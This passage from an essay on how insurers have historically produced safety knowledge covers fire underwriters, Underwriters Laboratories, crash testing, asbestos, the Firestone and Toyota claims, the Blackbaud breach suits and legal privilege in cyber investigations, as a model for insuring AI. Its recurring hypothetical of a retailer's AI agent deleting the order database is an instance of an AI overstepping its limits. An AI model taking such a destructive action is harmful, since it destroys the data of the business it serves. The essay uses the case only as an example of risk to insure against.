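The National Board of Fire Underwriters, a trade association of fire insurers, also dates from 1866. *Fifty Years of a Civilizing Force* (Brearley, 1916), the Board's authorized history, traces it to a committee on uniform prices and agents' commissions. Fire losses had risen from $29 million in 1864 to $43 million in 1865 while insurers were undercutting one another, and the Board first tried to stop the undercutting. It struggled to do so for decades. In 1901 it dropped uniform premiums from its list of purposes, which by then included safer buildings, better water supplies and better fire departments. *Insurance for Physical Climate Risk Management* (Crawford and Goh, 2025) instead describes the Board as an effort to reduce fire risk from the start.

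In February 1904 a fire in Baltimore destroyed $50 million of property, and insurers had to cover about $30 million of it. Some supposedly fireproof buildings had failed. One expert told the Board that anyone who studied past fires could have predicted everything that happened in Baltimore, and the Board set up a Committee of Twenty to find out which city might be next. By May 1906 its engineers had examined 55 large cities, looking at water supplies, fire departments, alarms and how buildings were packed together. The work cost $183,635, or about $3,300 per city.

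The Board avoided the spillover problem by charging all its members a levy. In 1907, the levy was 50 cents per $1,000 of premiums, which came to about $98,000.

The surveys got cities to spend money, although the histories give different amounts. Crawford and Goh report that 43 of the inspected cities spent $5 million on fire defenses within 18 months of the committee's first report. Brearley reports more than $37 million for 42 cities. They may be counting different things, but even the lower figure is 27 times the cost of the surveys. St. Louis carried out 55% of the committee's suggestions within a year.

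San Francisco was not among the 42 cities. In October 1905 the committee reported that San Francisco had "violated all underwriting traditions and precedents by not burning up", and mostly credited its fire department's vigilance. Six months later an earthquake started dozens of fires and broke the water mains, and about 25,000 buildings burned. The engineers had correctly identified the main hazard, a crowded business district surrounded by wooden houses, though they had not foreseen the earthquake. The losses wiped out all the underwriting profit that American fire insurers had made since 1860.

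This is one of the clearest cases of insurers acquiring safety knowledge before a loss, but the people who received that knowledge and could have used it did not. Other cities were also slow to act. In 1909 a national association of credit managers complained that city authorities too often received such reports with "an indifference akin to contempt".

### Electricity

*Underwriters Laboratories, Inc* recounts that fires kept breaking out at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, which had 100,000 electric light bulbs, and that this worried the city's fire insurers. They brought in William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, to inspect the wiring. According to UL's *129 Years*, Merrill then set up a laboratory with $350 of equipment and signed its first test report in March 1894. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories, now called UL. In 1895 three people carried out 75 tests there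 on a budget of $3,000. The National Board became its main financial supporter, and by 1916 the annual budget was $300,000.

A second hazard, acetylene gas, helped the laboratory grow. The gas had come into use for lighting, and the crude machines that generated it tended to explode. Insurers in Chicago, Boston and Atlanta each studied the problem and began publishing conflicting reports. Brearley (1923), in *A Symbol of Safety*, an authorized history of the laboratory, explains that the National Board responded by concentrating the testing in Chicago. Sharing one laboratory saved money and gave manufacturers a single set of findings.

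The tests were easy to describe and repeat. To judge a fire hose, the staff stretched a strip of its rubber until it snapped, then pumped water into a length of the hose until it burst. Some fire chiefs had claimed they could judge rubber by chewing it. To test matches, the staff used a small device to drop a weight on one head after another and see which caught fire. Engineers turned switches on and off 6,000 times. To test building columns, they built a furnace under a hydraulic press, so that a column bore the weight of many stories while as hot as it would be in a burning city. Such tests could show both why a product failed and whether a different design would do better, which a lawsuit over one burned building would seldom do.

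Insurers also learned from fires. The Board's Electrical Bureau collected hundreds of short reports, each giving the cause of a fire. In one, a tailor's shop left two electric irons on overnight. In another, a window dresser put a broken lamp among flammable fabrics, causing a $1,500 loss. In both cases the policyholder or its staff seem to have made the mistake, so the insurer would have had nobody to sue. An insurer that investigated only to recover money might never have written these reports, yet they describe the kind of accident that other shops could avoid.

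The reports were much less useful for estimating how often electricity caused fires. Even when insurers cooperated, their counts differed by a factor of ten. An insurance journal counted 750 electrical fires in 1900. The Electrical Bureau listed 2,650 for the year that ended in April 1900, and a committee of the Board estimated about 8,000 small ones.

They put what they knew about causes into the National Electrical Code, a set of rules for safe wiring. The Board distributed 30,000 copies of a revised edition, and by April 1901 the code was in force in 125 cities. Products needed a different approach because shoppers can't tell good insulation from bad by looking at it, and in 1906 Merrill introduced a label. UL's *Lessons Learned From Chicago’s Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire* attributes the idea partly to that fire, after which it became obvious how easily companies could sell fire-protection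 products that did not work. By 1922 the laboratory was issuing 50 million labels a month, as many as in all of 1915.

It is hard to say how many fires all this prevented. American fire losses rose by more than 1,000% between 1865 and 1922, while the population rose by 200%. UL (2019) recounts that in 1922 the Board's own members were dismayed at the losses after so much work on prevention. But the country had far more to burn by then, including gasoline and celluloid film, and the losses might have been even higher without codes and labels. Still, the totals don't support the claim that insurers had brought fire under control.

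Greater Boston appointed a fire-prevention commissioner in the fall of 1914, and its property losses for the first seven months of 1915 were $983,858 lower than in the same months of 1914. New York had 1,002 fewer fires in 1915, after its firefighters made about 1.5 million inspections. These programs were run by cities rather than insurers, and a single year's change could easily be luck.

Crawford and Goh give the Board and the laboratory much of the credit for a more recent fall in the number of American homes affected by fire, from more than 750,000 in 1980 to just over 350,000 in 2023. Building codes and safer appliances probably helped, but Americans also smoked much less by 2023. Most of the insurers' work that Crawford and Goh describe was finished long before 1980, so it can't easily explain why the fall came when it did.

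### Cars and hurricanes

Three insurance associations, whose members sold 80% of American car insurance, founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959. At first it mainly supported other organizations' safety campaigns. It became a research body in 1968 under William Haddon, who had been the first head of the federal highway safety agency.

The institute crashed cars and published the results. Its 1969 bumper tests led to the first federal bumper standards. Its 1973 crash tests led to new federal rules on fuel systems, meant to prevent leaks and fires after a car was hit from behind. In 1976 a congressional committee watched highlights of tests in which airbags protected dummies in frontal collisions. In 1990 two Chrysler LeBarons with airbags collided head-on, and both drivers escaped with minor injuries. One real accident is weak evidence by itself, but the outcome agreed with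 the test results.

It is uncertain how much this reduced road deaths. Trout, Dattani and Kvist write in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that the institute contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. Dattani and Kvist founded a company that develops standards for AI insurance, and Trout advises it, so all three have an interest in the comparison. The institute didn't exist until 1959 and did little research until 1968, so it cannot have contributed to the improvement before then. Roads, emergency medicine and attitudes to drunk driving also changed in later decades. Rules that followed particular tests are stronger evidence of the institute's effect than the overall death rate.

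The evidence is stronger for FORTIFIED, a standard for storm-resistant houses published by the Insurance Institute for Business & Home Safety, which insurers also fund. After Hurricane Sally, a study in Alabama found that houses built to the standard were at least 55% less likely to produce a claim. It estimated that insurers in the study would have saved roughly $100 million to $112 million if every house had met the standard. People who pay for a stronger roof may also look after their houses better, which would make the standard look more effective than it is. Even so, the study compared houses that met the standard with houses that didn't in the same storm, and nobody seems to have made a similar comparison for the early electrical code.

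### What recovery suits contributed

None of these institutions depended on suing anyone. Hartford Steam Boiler paid its inspectors from premiums, the National Board charged its members, and car insurers supported the highway institute directly. Insurers funded the work in response to a series of explosions, fires and crashes that they were paying for or expected to pay for.

American practice may have given fire insurers little choice. Brearley writes that in parts of Europe, a man whose fire spread to his neighbor's house might have to pay for both houses, and had to prove that he had taken proper precautions. In the United States, careless people seldom faced any consequences. Brearley thought the European system would produce "miraculous results" in America. At the time, fires normally cost Americans $2 a head each year, compared with 33 cents in six European countries. Much of that gap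 was probably due to the amount of wood in American cities. If liability helped, it would have done so mainly by making people careful with stoves and candles, as with the drivers in the no-fault studies, and not by teaching anyone something new about fire.

The Board did pursue arsonists. Over 34 years it offered nearly $1.9 million in rewards for catching them, which led to 386 convictions. These accounted for fewer than 5% of arson cases. The Board valued the rewards mainly as a deterrent, and claimed that posting one in a town immediately reduced suspicious fires there.

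Laboratories may have helped recovery suits more than the suits helped them. If a customer's warehouse burns down because a hose burst, and no one has tested hoses before, the insurer can only argue that the hose should have held. Once a standard is published, the insurer can test a piece of the same hose and show that it falls short. This makes the suit cheaper and more likely to succeed, but someone has to do the research behind the standard first.

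### What the successes had in common

In each case, one organization could spread the cost over most of the market. The National Board's members collected more than 90% of American fire premiums in 1875, the founders of the highway institute held 80% of the car insurance market, and Hartford Steam Boiler had no competitors until 1883. Such cooperation can fail. By 1888 the Board had shrunk to about 25 companies, and it had to rebuild its membership before it could afford laboratories and surveys.

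The products also stayed the same for long enough to be worth studying. A finding about rubber hose remained true for years. The laboratory protected this stability by forbidding manufacturers to change a labeled product without its consent, even to improve it. That rule would be very hard to apply to an AI developer that updates its model every few months. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) suggests that insurers could cover a developer's whole business for a year at a time and reassess it after a major change, such as a new frontier model. This would keep the price of insurance up to date, but it would not stop last year's research from becoming obsolete.

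The tests were also easy to repeat. If a hose burst at a certain pressure, another length of the same hose would burst at about the same pressure, so a skeptical manufacturer could check the result. The retailer's AI agent, however, might delete the order database once and then behave perfectly the next 50 times. Repeated runs would measure only the probability of a deletion, and a small change in the agent's instructions might alter it.

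Finally, losses were frequent. The United States had about 1,500 fires a day in the 1910s, so insurers had plenty of cases to learn from. They would soon notice if a common type of product was dangerous, and they had a financial reason to act quickly. Routine AI failures may well become frequent enough to study this way. For the rarest and worst failures, insurers would have to rely on inspection, as they do with nuclear plants.

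### When manufacturers pay for the tests

Underwriters Laboratories no longer depends on insurers and is funded by fees from the companies whose products it tests. This looks like a conflict of interest, because needing repeat business from those companies gives it a reason to be lenient. Weil, a law professor who wants AI developers to carry compulsory liability insurance, makes the same objection to proposals to let AI developers choose and pay their own safety auditors. But Weil thinks the laboratory's arrangement still works. In Weil's account, the laboratory earned its reputation while it answered to fire insurers, who lost money when it was wrong.

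The laboratory built at least part of its reputation while taking money from both insurers and manufacturers. Its 1901 charter already allowed it to contract with manufacturers. In 1916 the National Board was still its chief source of money, but manufacturers were also paying for inspections, and by 1923 the laboratory was billing some of them monthly.

Brearley's history of the laboratory gives an example of the danger. After a product passed, its grateful manufacturer gave each of the four engineers who had worked on it a watch worth $1,000. The engineers handed the watches to Merrill, who summoned the manufacturer and returned them after a heated hour-long meeting. The laboratory held the copyright to the book, which probably would not have included a story with a worse ending.

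Panels of outside specialists reviewed the laboratory's findings before it awarded a label, and competing manufacturers had to meet the same written standard. Its inspectors visited factories, sometimes without warning. One manufacturer with 12 plants thought these visits were unnecessary because its own rules were stricter. The laboratory's inspectors found that some plants were not testing the products correctly and that none of the company's own inspectors was rejecting defective ones. Fixing these problems took three years.

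Weil defends the arrangement by arguing that customers want safe products. The buyer of a toaster is usually the person whose kitchen would burn, so a label that no longer indicated safety would soon lose its value to manufacturers. At a Brooklyn auction in 1922, for example, a dealer paid $10 a hundred for electrical receptacles that the auctioneer had described as approved. When the dealer found out that they were not on the laboratory's list, the auctioneer had to sell them again, and the best offer was $4. Weil points out that this defense is weaker for AI, because much of the danger falls on outsiders who had no say in choosing the model, such as a company that suffers a cyberattack by somebody else's AI.

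A certified product can still be substandard. For years, Federal Pacific Electric sold circuit breakers with the UL mark for American homes. A circuit breaker is supposed to cut off the current before a wire overheats. In 1980 Reliance Electric, which had recently bought the company, disclosed that Federal Pacific had obtained the certification improperly. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal agency, confirmed that some breakers failed UL's tests. It closed its investigation in 1983 without deciding whether the breakers were dangerous in use, because finding out would have cost several million dollars.

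The manufacturer deceived UL, and UL's defenders can fairly say that it was not lenient, but its factory inspections were meant to catch such deception. The company that disclosed the deception had just spent its own money on the business, which fits Weil's argument that people look harder when they stand to lose from a mistake. The commission's decision shows how a safety question can remain open simply because nobody with an interest in the answer is willing to pay for it.

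### Asbestos

Builders used asbestos because it does not burn. A laboratory that tested it only for fire would have rated it highly, however good the tests were. Asbestos harmed people's lungs, and the harm took years or decades to appear.

In 1918 Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the insurer Prudential, wrote in a US Bureau of Labor Statistics bulletin that American and Canadian life insurers generally declined to cover asbestos workers because they assumed the work was unhealthy. Turning the workers away protected the insurers, so they had little financial reason to find out how much dust was harmful or how to make factories safer.

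One insurer, Metropolitan Life, did investigate asbestos disease. From 1929, its doctor Anthony Lanza studied 126 asbestos workers with their employers' cooperation. More than half had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs caused by the dust. The results were not published until 1935. Before publication, lawyers for Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos company, saw a draft and asked for changes that would make the disease look less serious. The published version included a more favorable comparison with silicosis, the lung disease caused by silica dust.

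In the insurers' defense, both findings were public. Anyone could read Hoffman's bulletin, and Lanza's paper appeared in the journal of the US Public Health Service. Employers and governments could have acted on them but mostly did not, much as San Francisco had ignored the Board's engineers. Hoffman had also described an assumed cause rather than a proven one. But an insurer that had to pay for every sick worker would have had a much stronger reason to continue the research and publicize the results.

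The public did not learn how asbestos companies had influenced Lanza's paper until the 1970s, when lawyers for injured workers obtained the companies' letters through discovery.

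## Recovery suits and claim files: what they revealed and what stayed sealed

Lawsuits by victims can expose hidden dangers, as the asbestos letters show. Recovery suits that did the same are harder to find. The best-documented candidates are two car-safety scandals, in which the insurer State Farm held relevant claims years before the main recalls, and the suits that followed the data breach at Blackbaud. In each case insurers, regulators and the company were all gathering evidence, so working out who learned what from whom takes some care.

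### Firestone tires

In August 2000 Firestone recalled about 6.5 million tires, most of them on Ford Explorers. The tread could come apart on the road, and an Explorer that lost a tread was more likely than an ordinary car to roll over. By early September the known death toll was 88.

State Farm, the largest American car insurer, had noticed a pattern two years earlier. Samuel Boyden, who analyzed claims at its headquarters, told the House Committee on Commerce (2001) that local claims staff who saw something odd could phone headquarters to ask whether a recall or investigation was under way. His unit got one call about a Firestone ATX tire in June 1998 and three more in July. He searched older records, found more cases, and on July 22 emailed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that investigates vehicle defects. The email mentioned 21 reports of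 failed tires, 14 of them on Explorers. Two people had died in these accidents.

NHTSA did not follow up. Boyden mentioned ten more cases by phone in mid-1999 and about 35 more that December. In February 2000, a Houston television station broadcast a report on the tires, and viewers began calling the agency. NHTSA opened an investigation in May, more than 21 months after Boyden's email.

State Farm's efforts to recover its losses helped produce that email. The company testified that it sought compensation from the manufacturer when a product had contributed to a loss, and that headquarters gave claims staff information to help them do so. The calls that alerted Boyden came through this system. Without it, the 21 reports might have stayed in local offices around the country.

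But emailing a regulator doesn't recover an insurer's money, and State Farm had other reasons to do it. It already exchanged information with NHTSA on about 150 investigations and evaluations a year, and it had fought for airbags since the 1970s. It also insured one in five American cars, so it could expect roughly a fifth of what a recall saved all car insurers combined.

Nobody seems to have learned much from the recovery claims themselves. State Farm's headquarters knew of at least six against Firestone, and settlements of such claims usually included no admission of blame. State Farm used the claims to look for trends but did not send them to NHTSA. Insurance Journal reported at the time that a spokesman also denied that the insurer had alerted Firestone to the trend, saying it had only sought reimbursement in individual cases.

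Firestone already had far more informative figures than State Farm's. It had been receiving injury and damage claims over these tires since 1992, about 1,800 in all. One factory, in Decatur, Illinois, made 17% to 18% of the tires but accounted for 57% of the tread separations in 1999, about six times the rate per tire at the other factories. According to a 1999 memo that congressional investigators found, Firestone's lawyers had reservations about offering new tires to customers in Saudi Arabia, partly because the company would then have to notify the US Department of Transportation.

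NHTSA later used Firestone's claims database to study tires that the company had not recalled. These had failed less often, but they had also spent less time on the road. When NHTSA compared tires after similar periods of service, those from two other factories showed much the same trend as the recalled ones. State Farm could not have made this comparison because its staff phoned in cases only when they chose to, and headquarters did not know how many of its customers had had the same accident.

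State Farm could say little about the first three of the four questions. It had identified a type of tire and a type of vehicle, but not why the tires failed, and Boyden was careful to say that the company reported trends in claims rather than defects. It had no failure rate and had not tested a remedy. Its finding reached an agency that could act on it, but the agency didn't.

The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Office of Defects Investigation* (2002) helps explain why. NHTSA received more than 34,000 complaints a year. Its reviewers had no set method and only about 12 minutes to read each complaint, search for similar cases and decide whether to recommend an investigation. State Farm's reports were even harder to use because Boyden removed names and vehicle numbers to protect customers' privacy. Boyden also did not believe that NHTSA put such reports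 in its public database.

Boyden took the silence to mean that someone had looked into it and found too few cases to worry about. Clarence Ditlow, who ran the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, thought 21 was "almost astronomical", because NHTSA often opened an investigation after only two complaints.

Congress responded in October 2000 with the TREAD Act, which requires manufacturers to send NHTSA regular data on possible defects, including claims for property damage. Manufacturers were the obvious source because they could have far more complaints on file than the regulator. In one case in the inspector general's review, a company had received 1,411 complaints about failing transmissions, while NHTSA had received 32. An insurer that asks a tire maker to pay for a wrecked car is presumably making a property-damage claim. If so, it can now add to the regulator's data even if it only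 wants its money back. A similar rule for AI developers would give a regulator data on recovery claims even if every claim settled quietly.

The act placed no such duty on insurers. It told NHTSA to study whether collecting their data regularly would be feasible and useful. Insurers' trade associations said their claims information would not help detect defects, according to Insurance Journal. They had an interest in avoiding the paperwork, but their argument had some merit, since insurers keep records to settle claims, not to diagnose cars. NHTSA concluded that some of the data might be useful, such as records of fires that did not follow a crash.

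### Toyotas that accelerated on their own

State Farm got a much faster response about Toyotas. On February 27, 2004, it told NHTSA of five claims of unwanted acceleration in Toyota's 2002 Lexus ES 300. On March 2 it sent data on 34 more claims, mostly about Camrys, and two days later NHTSA opened a formal investigation. The Truth About Cars' *Toyota* (2010), which draws on several news reports, adds that the agency had known of the issue since December 2003. State Farm's figures may have prompted the investigation or arrived just as it was about to start.

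NHTSA closed the case that July without finding a defect. It investigated sudden acceleration in Toyotas six times in a decade and required little of the company. Joan Claybrook, a former head of the agency, thought it had not looked hard enough. Even so, 39 claims could not have shown whether the cars were defective. A car may surge because of a faulty throttle, a floor mat caught on the pedal or a driver who presses the wrong pedal, and an insurer will often have only the driver's account.

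In 2007 a recovery claim does seem to have reached the regulator. State Farm forwarded NHTSA a letter, dated September 7, that made a claim against Toyota over the crash of a 2005 Camry. NHTSA reviewed the letter and added it to its complaint database, according to the Associated Press' *State Farm* (2010). Officials told The Washington Times (2010) that a recall followed later that month. One letter about one crash is unlikely to have caused the recall. But NHTSA's staff searched the database for patterns, and no one had added State Farm's Firestone settlements to it.

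In April 2009 the agency asked State Farm for its list of claims alleging unintended acceleration across all vehicle models, according to Agence France-Presse's *U.S. Transportation Officials Aware of Toyota Problems in 2003* (2010). The list allowed a simple test of whether electronic throttles were to blame. Toyota had introduced them on the 2002 Camry and the 2005 Corolla. Charts that NHTSA (2010) gave to a congressional committee show the number of State Farm claims for each model year before and after the change.

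Such a comparison takes almost no work once the claims are in one place, and insurers could compare AI failures before and after a model update the same way. But no model year had more than about 30 claims. The charts also don't account for how many cars Toyota had sold, how long people had been driving them, or how much publicity the problem had received. NHTSA needed NASA engineers to examine the electronics.

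The Toyota data therefore reached people willing to investigate, but it did not supply a cause, a failure rate or a tested remedy. Apart from the 2007 letter, little of it depended on recovery, because State Farm would have had most of these files even if it had never sought reimbursement from Toyota.

### Travelers v. Blackbaud

The Blackbaud suits are closer to what an AI case might look like. One supplier ran software for thousands of customers, and one failure affected many of them at once. The evidence was on the supplier's own machines, and Travelers (2025) told the Delaware Supreme Court that this kept its policyholders from effectively investigating the breach themselves. The retailer whose AI agent deleted its order database would have the same difficulty investigating the developer's model.

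The hacker got into Blackbaud's systems on February 7, 2020, and went unnoticed until May. By then the hacker had copied more than a million files concerning over 13,000 customers, about a quarter of Blackbaud's customers. In July Blackbaud told customers that the hacker had not reached bank details or Social Security numbers. In September it disclosed that the hacker might have reached some of both. It also sent customers a "Toolkit" to help them decide whether they had to notify their donors. Many customers hired lawyers and forensic firms, and 97 of them were insured by the companies that later sued Blackbaud. Travelers paid its policyholders $1,558,086, and Philadelphia Indemnity and its fellow plaintiffs paid theirs more than $600,000.

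Travelers filed its suit in December 2022. Its complaint and Philadelphia Indemnity's were thin. They argued, in essence, that Blackbaud had promised reasonable security, had suffered a breach, and must therefore have broken its promise. Judge Kathleen Miller dismissed both in March 2024, calling the contract claims circular and conclusory. A breach proved little by itself because breaches were so common. By one estimate, 83% of organizations had more than one in 2022.

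In May 2024 the insurers filed new complaints with far more detail about Blackbaud's security. Miller dismissed these too in April 2025, and did not let the insurers amend them again. This time it was mainly because the insurers had not specified what data each client had stored, which privacy laws applied to that client and what kinds of expenses it had incurred, and because Miller saw nothing in the contract that tied Blackbaud to those expenses.

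The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision on February 13, 2026. Seitz reasoned that Blackbaud could defend itself without a separate account from each client because it controlled its own systems and knew what information the hacker had accessed. The insurers could plead all their clients' claims together and leave the details for discovery.

Two lawyers writing in Law360 regard the decision as a landmark, although they say it reads at first like "a procedural correction". *Del. Justices Clear Key Hurdle For Cyber Incident Recovery* (Gross, 2026) reports that other specialists thought the decision might be pivotal for later cyber recovery suits. They are probably right, because claims too small to sue over separately can be worth pursuing together.

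### Who found out how the hacker got in

The second round of complaints contains a fairly specific explanation of the breach. As far as the court opinions show, most of that explanation came from people other than the insurers.

| What the insurers alleged | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The hacker used a customer's password and moved freely among Blackbaud's hosted systems, which a second login step might have prevented | Kudelski Security, a firm that Blackbaud hired |
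| Blackbaud kept unencrypted data on obsolete servers that did not get security updates | Concerns from Blackbaud staff and a former security analyst |
| Remote access was so risky that staff sometimes shut machines down | The same former analyst |
| Blackbaud staff knew by the end of July 2020 that the hacker had reached bank details | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
| Blackbaud had other security failings | The Federal Trade Commission |
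| Clients paid for lawyers, forensic firms, mailings and credit monitoring | The insurers' own claims |

The opinions do not give a source for every allegation, including the one that Blackbaud kept former customers' data for years longer than it needed to. The insurers may have investigated more than the table suggests. The first complaints, which Travelers filed before Blackbaud had settled with any regulator, already mentioned obsolete data and vendors' warnings about databases due for retirement. But the more detailed allegations appeared only after Blackbaud had settled with the SEC in March 2023 and with state attorneys general that October.

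The insurers paid for the forensic firms their clients hired to establish what data they had stored, whose it was and when the breach had occurred, so that the clients could notify the right people. That work did not explain how the hacker got in. Kudelski, working inside Blackbaud's systems, had reported on that within about two months. Companies often claim legal privilege to keep such reports from their opponents, but the insurers were able to cite this one.

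These findings are real safety knowledge, because any company that hosts other people's data can check whether it has unpatched servers, lacks a second login step or keeps old records for no reason. Kudelski and the regulators deserve most of the credit. The insurers put the findings into another public record, which may have helped somebody. But nobody in the case has estimated how often these weaknesses lead to a breach or measured how many breaches a second login step prevents.

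The insurers knew the cost better than anyone else. Travelers gave the court a list of its 78 affected clients and the amount it had paid each one, an average of about $20,000. That list is useful to an underwriter pricing the risk of a supplier's failure, but it would not help an engineer prevent one. The suit is also unlikely to push Blackbaud to improve its security, because the company has already paid regulators more than $50 million, nearly 20 times what the insurers are seeking.

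Discovery could still turn up something new. All three rulings concerned the wording of the complaints, and the last came six years after the attack. But the discovery that Seitz describes is largely about how each client responded to the breach and what it spent, so the parties could easily put more effort into examining costs such as postage and legal fees than into examining the servers.

A related suit shows how much depends on the customer's contract. Trinity Health, a hospital system, had required Blackbaud to report, within ten days of any breach, which patients' records had been accessed. Blackbaud's report left out details that Trinity needed, so Trinity had to work out for itself that the breach had affected about 3.2 million patients. Trinity and its insurer, Aspen American, sued, and in 2023 a federal court in Indiana found that they had adequately alleged that Blackbaud caused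 their costs. Miller distinguished the case partly because the other clients' contracts did not require such a report. A retailer that wants to know why its AI agent failed might learn more from a contractual right to a timely incident report than from suing.

### Legal bars to recovery

Blackbaud's contracts also limited what any client could recover to $25,000 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. Since Travelers paid about $20,000 per client, that cap may cost it fairly little. A second clause, which excludes consequential damages, is a greater threat to the insurers' claims. Blackbaud argues that it covers the clients' legal and notification expenses. The insurers say those expenses are direct damages and that the clause is unenforceable anyway. The courts have yet to decide. If Blackbaud wins that argument, the insurers could recover nothing even if they prove everything they allege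 about the servers.

Caps discourage suits most when a single customer has a large loss. The AI developer's standard contract capped the retailer's claim at $36,000, too little to justify a suit that would cost $50,000. Suppose instead that the same fault hit 97 such retailers, and that one insurer covered them all and paid each at least $36,000. The insurer could then claim about $3.5 million. A $40,000 investigation that raised its chance of winning from 30% to 60% would add about $1 million to its expected recovery. So a fault that many customers share is the most likely to get a proper investigation, provided the insurer can combine the claims. It may be unable to do so if the contracts require each dispute to be arbitrated separately.

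An insurer with a weak contract claim may sue for negligence instead, but it then often has to overcome the economic loss rule. In most American states, a business that has lost only money, without any injury or damage to other property, generally has to rely on its contract. The rule stops companies from using negligence law to escape bargains they have signed. The law is unsettled on whether deleted data counts as damaged property, so the rule may or may not bar a negligence claim by the retailer's insurer.

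The economic loss rule also affects what a suit can reveal. In a negligence case, the insurer's lawyers would ask how the developer tested its model, which dangers it knew about, and what a careful competitor would have done. They would have less reason to ask these questions in a contract case.

In a waiver of subrogation, a customer agrees in advance that its insurer will not pursue the supplier to recover what it paid on a claim. Such waivers are common in leases and building contracts, where several insured companies share a site and would rather claim on their own policies than sue one another. This is a sensible way to save legal fees, but it also removes one of the insurer's reasons to pay for an investigation. An AI developer that put a waiver in its standard terms would remove that reason for the insurers of all its customers.

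Even a valid claim may never reach a court. Many American insurers have agreed to take certain recovery claims against one another, especially over car accidents, to private arbitration. Arbitration is quick and cheap, but outsiders seldom see the evidence or the reasons for a decision. Little is lost when the dispute is about who ran a red light, but if the retailer's insurer and the developer's insurer arbitrated their dispute, what they learned about the agent would probably stay in their claim files.

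### Settlements and silence

State Farm hadn't sent the regulator its settlements with Firestone, even though they weren't secret. Herman Brandau, a lawyer for the insurer, told the House Committee on Commerce that the ones it had checked contained no confidentiality agreement, so State Farm was free to discuss them.

Secrecy was a bigger problem in lawsuits by Explorer owners and their families. Ditlow testified that by late 1999 the Center for Auto Safety had heard that Ford and Firestone were settling product-liability suits with gag orders. Companies may care less about secrecy in recovery claims because these claims often concern the price of a wrecked car rather than a death. That is a guess from one example, and it may not hold for AI. A developer that sells one model to thousands of businesses would have good reason to hide a fault in it, even if the first claim were small.

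Regulators can also withhold safety information. Ditlow criticized NHTSA for not publishing its list of the 88 deaths, which would have shown the factory, size and model of each tire. The agency had also stopped giving outsiders the names of people who complained. Ditlow's group used to phone these people and ask for the identification number on the tire, which most complaints left out. By 2000 only the manufacturers could get the names, and only if the owner had agreed.

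Court orders and settlement agreements long kept data about Goodyear's motorhome tires secret, until a judge ordered its release (Segarra, 2018, *Faulty Goodyear Tires May Have Caused Scores of Deaths and Injuries*). NHTSA then investigated and found that the tires may have killed or injured up to 95 people over two decades. An insurer suing an AI developer could expect a similar offer of more money in return for secrecy. It would have little reason to refuse, since it sued to recover its money.

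## Interviews with cyber insurers and investigators

After a data breach, an insurer may have no findings for a secrecy clause to hide, because lawyers often stop investigators from writing down the cause. Cyber insurance is the closest recent parallel to AI insurance. It covers software whose weaknesses change quickly, and insurers and governments hoped that insuring the risk would help them understand it. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to expand the cyber insurance market, because it believed insurers would use their claims data to learn which security measures were effective.

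*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) and *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) examine what insurers learn from a breach in practice. Both papers draw on the same 69 interviews, so they are one body of evidence. Between 2020 and 2022, the researchers interviewed 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators, 16 people in insurance and five others, including regulators, for 30 to 60 minutes each. They also looked up which outside firms 24 cyber insurers recommended to customers. The interviews included people from 70% of the law firms and 65% of the investigation firms that had ties to more than two insurers.

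### How lawyers take charge of an investigation

A company that discovers a breach usually calls the hotline on its cyber policy, and a law firm often answers. The lawyer recommends a forensic firm from the insurer's panel, a list of firms the insurer has approved in advance. Panel firms typically discount their rates by about 30%. A few law firms get much of the work. Four held 38% of the law firms' ties with insurers, and one worked with 80% of the insurers.

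The lawyer then hires the forensic firm, usually through a contract that the client also signs. This arrangement is meant to use two American legal rules. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications about legal advice, including those with consultants who help the lawyer give it. Work-product immunity protects material that lawyers and their consultants prepare because they reasonably expect a lawsuit. If either rule applies, the client can generally refuse to hand over the investigators' report in discovery. The investigation therefore has to look like part of the client's legal defense rather than ordinary repair work.

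To keep up that appearance, lawyers also control who talks to whom. Some insist on joining every substantive call and being copied on every email, though most let investigators ask the client's staff directly for things like logs. Some prefer to hire a new forensic firm even when the client already has one, because a court may treat the existing firm's work as ordinary business. The new investigators then have to learn the network during an emergency.

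These precautions can fail. In 2019 a breach at Capital One exposed the personal data of 100 million customers. The bank's law firm directed an investigation by Mandiant, a forensic company, which wrote a full report on how the bank's defenses had failed and what it should fix. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give the report to customers who were suing, because the bank had not shown that the report would have been much different without the threat of a lawsuit. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant before the breach, and it had shared the report with technical staff and managers.

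Many lawyers responded by making sure there was no report to hand over. None of the 23 breach lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues questioned always encouraged a final written report, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. One lawyer estimated that 75% of cases produced a written report before the Capital One ruling and at most 25% did afterwards. A forensic investigator said that lawyers asked for a formal report in less than 5% of cases.

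When lawyers do allow a report, they often edit it. One lawyer asked for no adjectives or adverbs. An investigator recalled arguing for two or three days over whether to describe a server as vulnerable. Several lawyers kept recommendations out of reports. If investigators list nine improvements and the company makes only three, the other six could become evidence of negligence after the next breach.

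Lawyers were most willing to allow a report when the company's defenses had been good and least willing when they had been terrible. So even a complete collection of the reports would include too few of the breaches people could learn the most from.

### What the insurer hears

Insurers pay for much of the forensic work but almost never see the findings in writing. Woods and colleagues report that one of the largest American cyber insurers sees a forensic report in less than 5% of its claims. Usually the lawyer answers a few factual questions by phone. A broker said some lawyers showed insurers slides but would not let them keep copies or take photographs.

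Insurers complained that these conversations were too vague to improve their underwriting and were sometimes inaccurate, because the information had passed through several people. After heavy ransomware losses in 2020, one underwriter overhauled the company's approach to the risk, but admitted relying on personal understanding rather than "real data".

Insurers could insist on seeing more of the forensic reports, but most do not. A cyber policy often covers lawsuits against the policyholder as well as the immediate costs of the breach, so a damaging report could cost the insurer money. Insurers also worry that customers will leave for a less demanding competitor. Some would not know how to use a report. Underwriters were keener to see reports than claims staff were, which suggests that few insurers were using them to find someone to sue.

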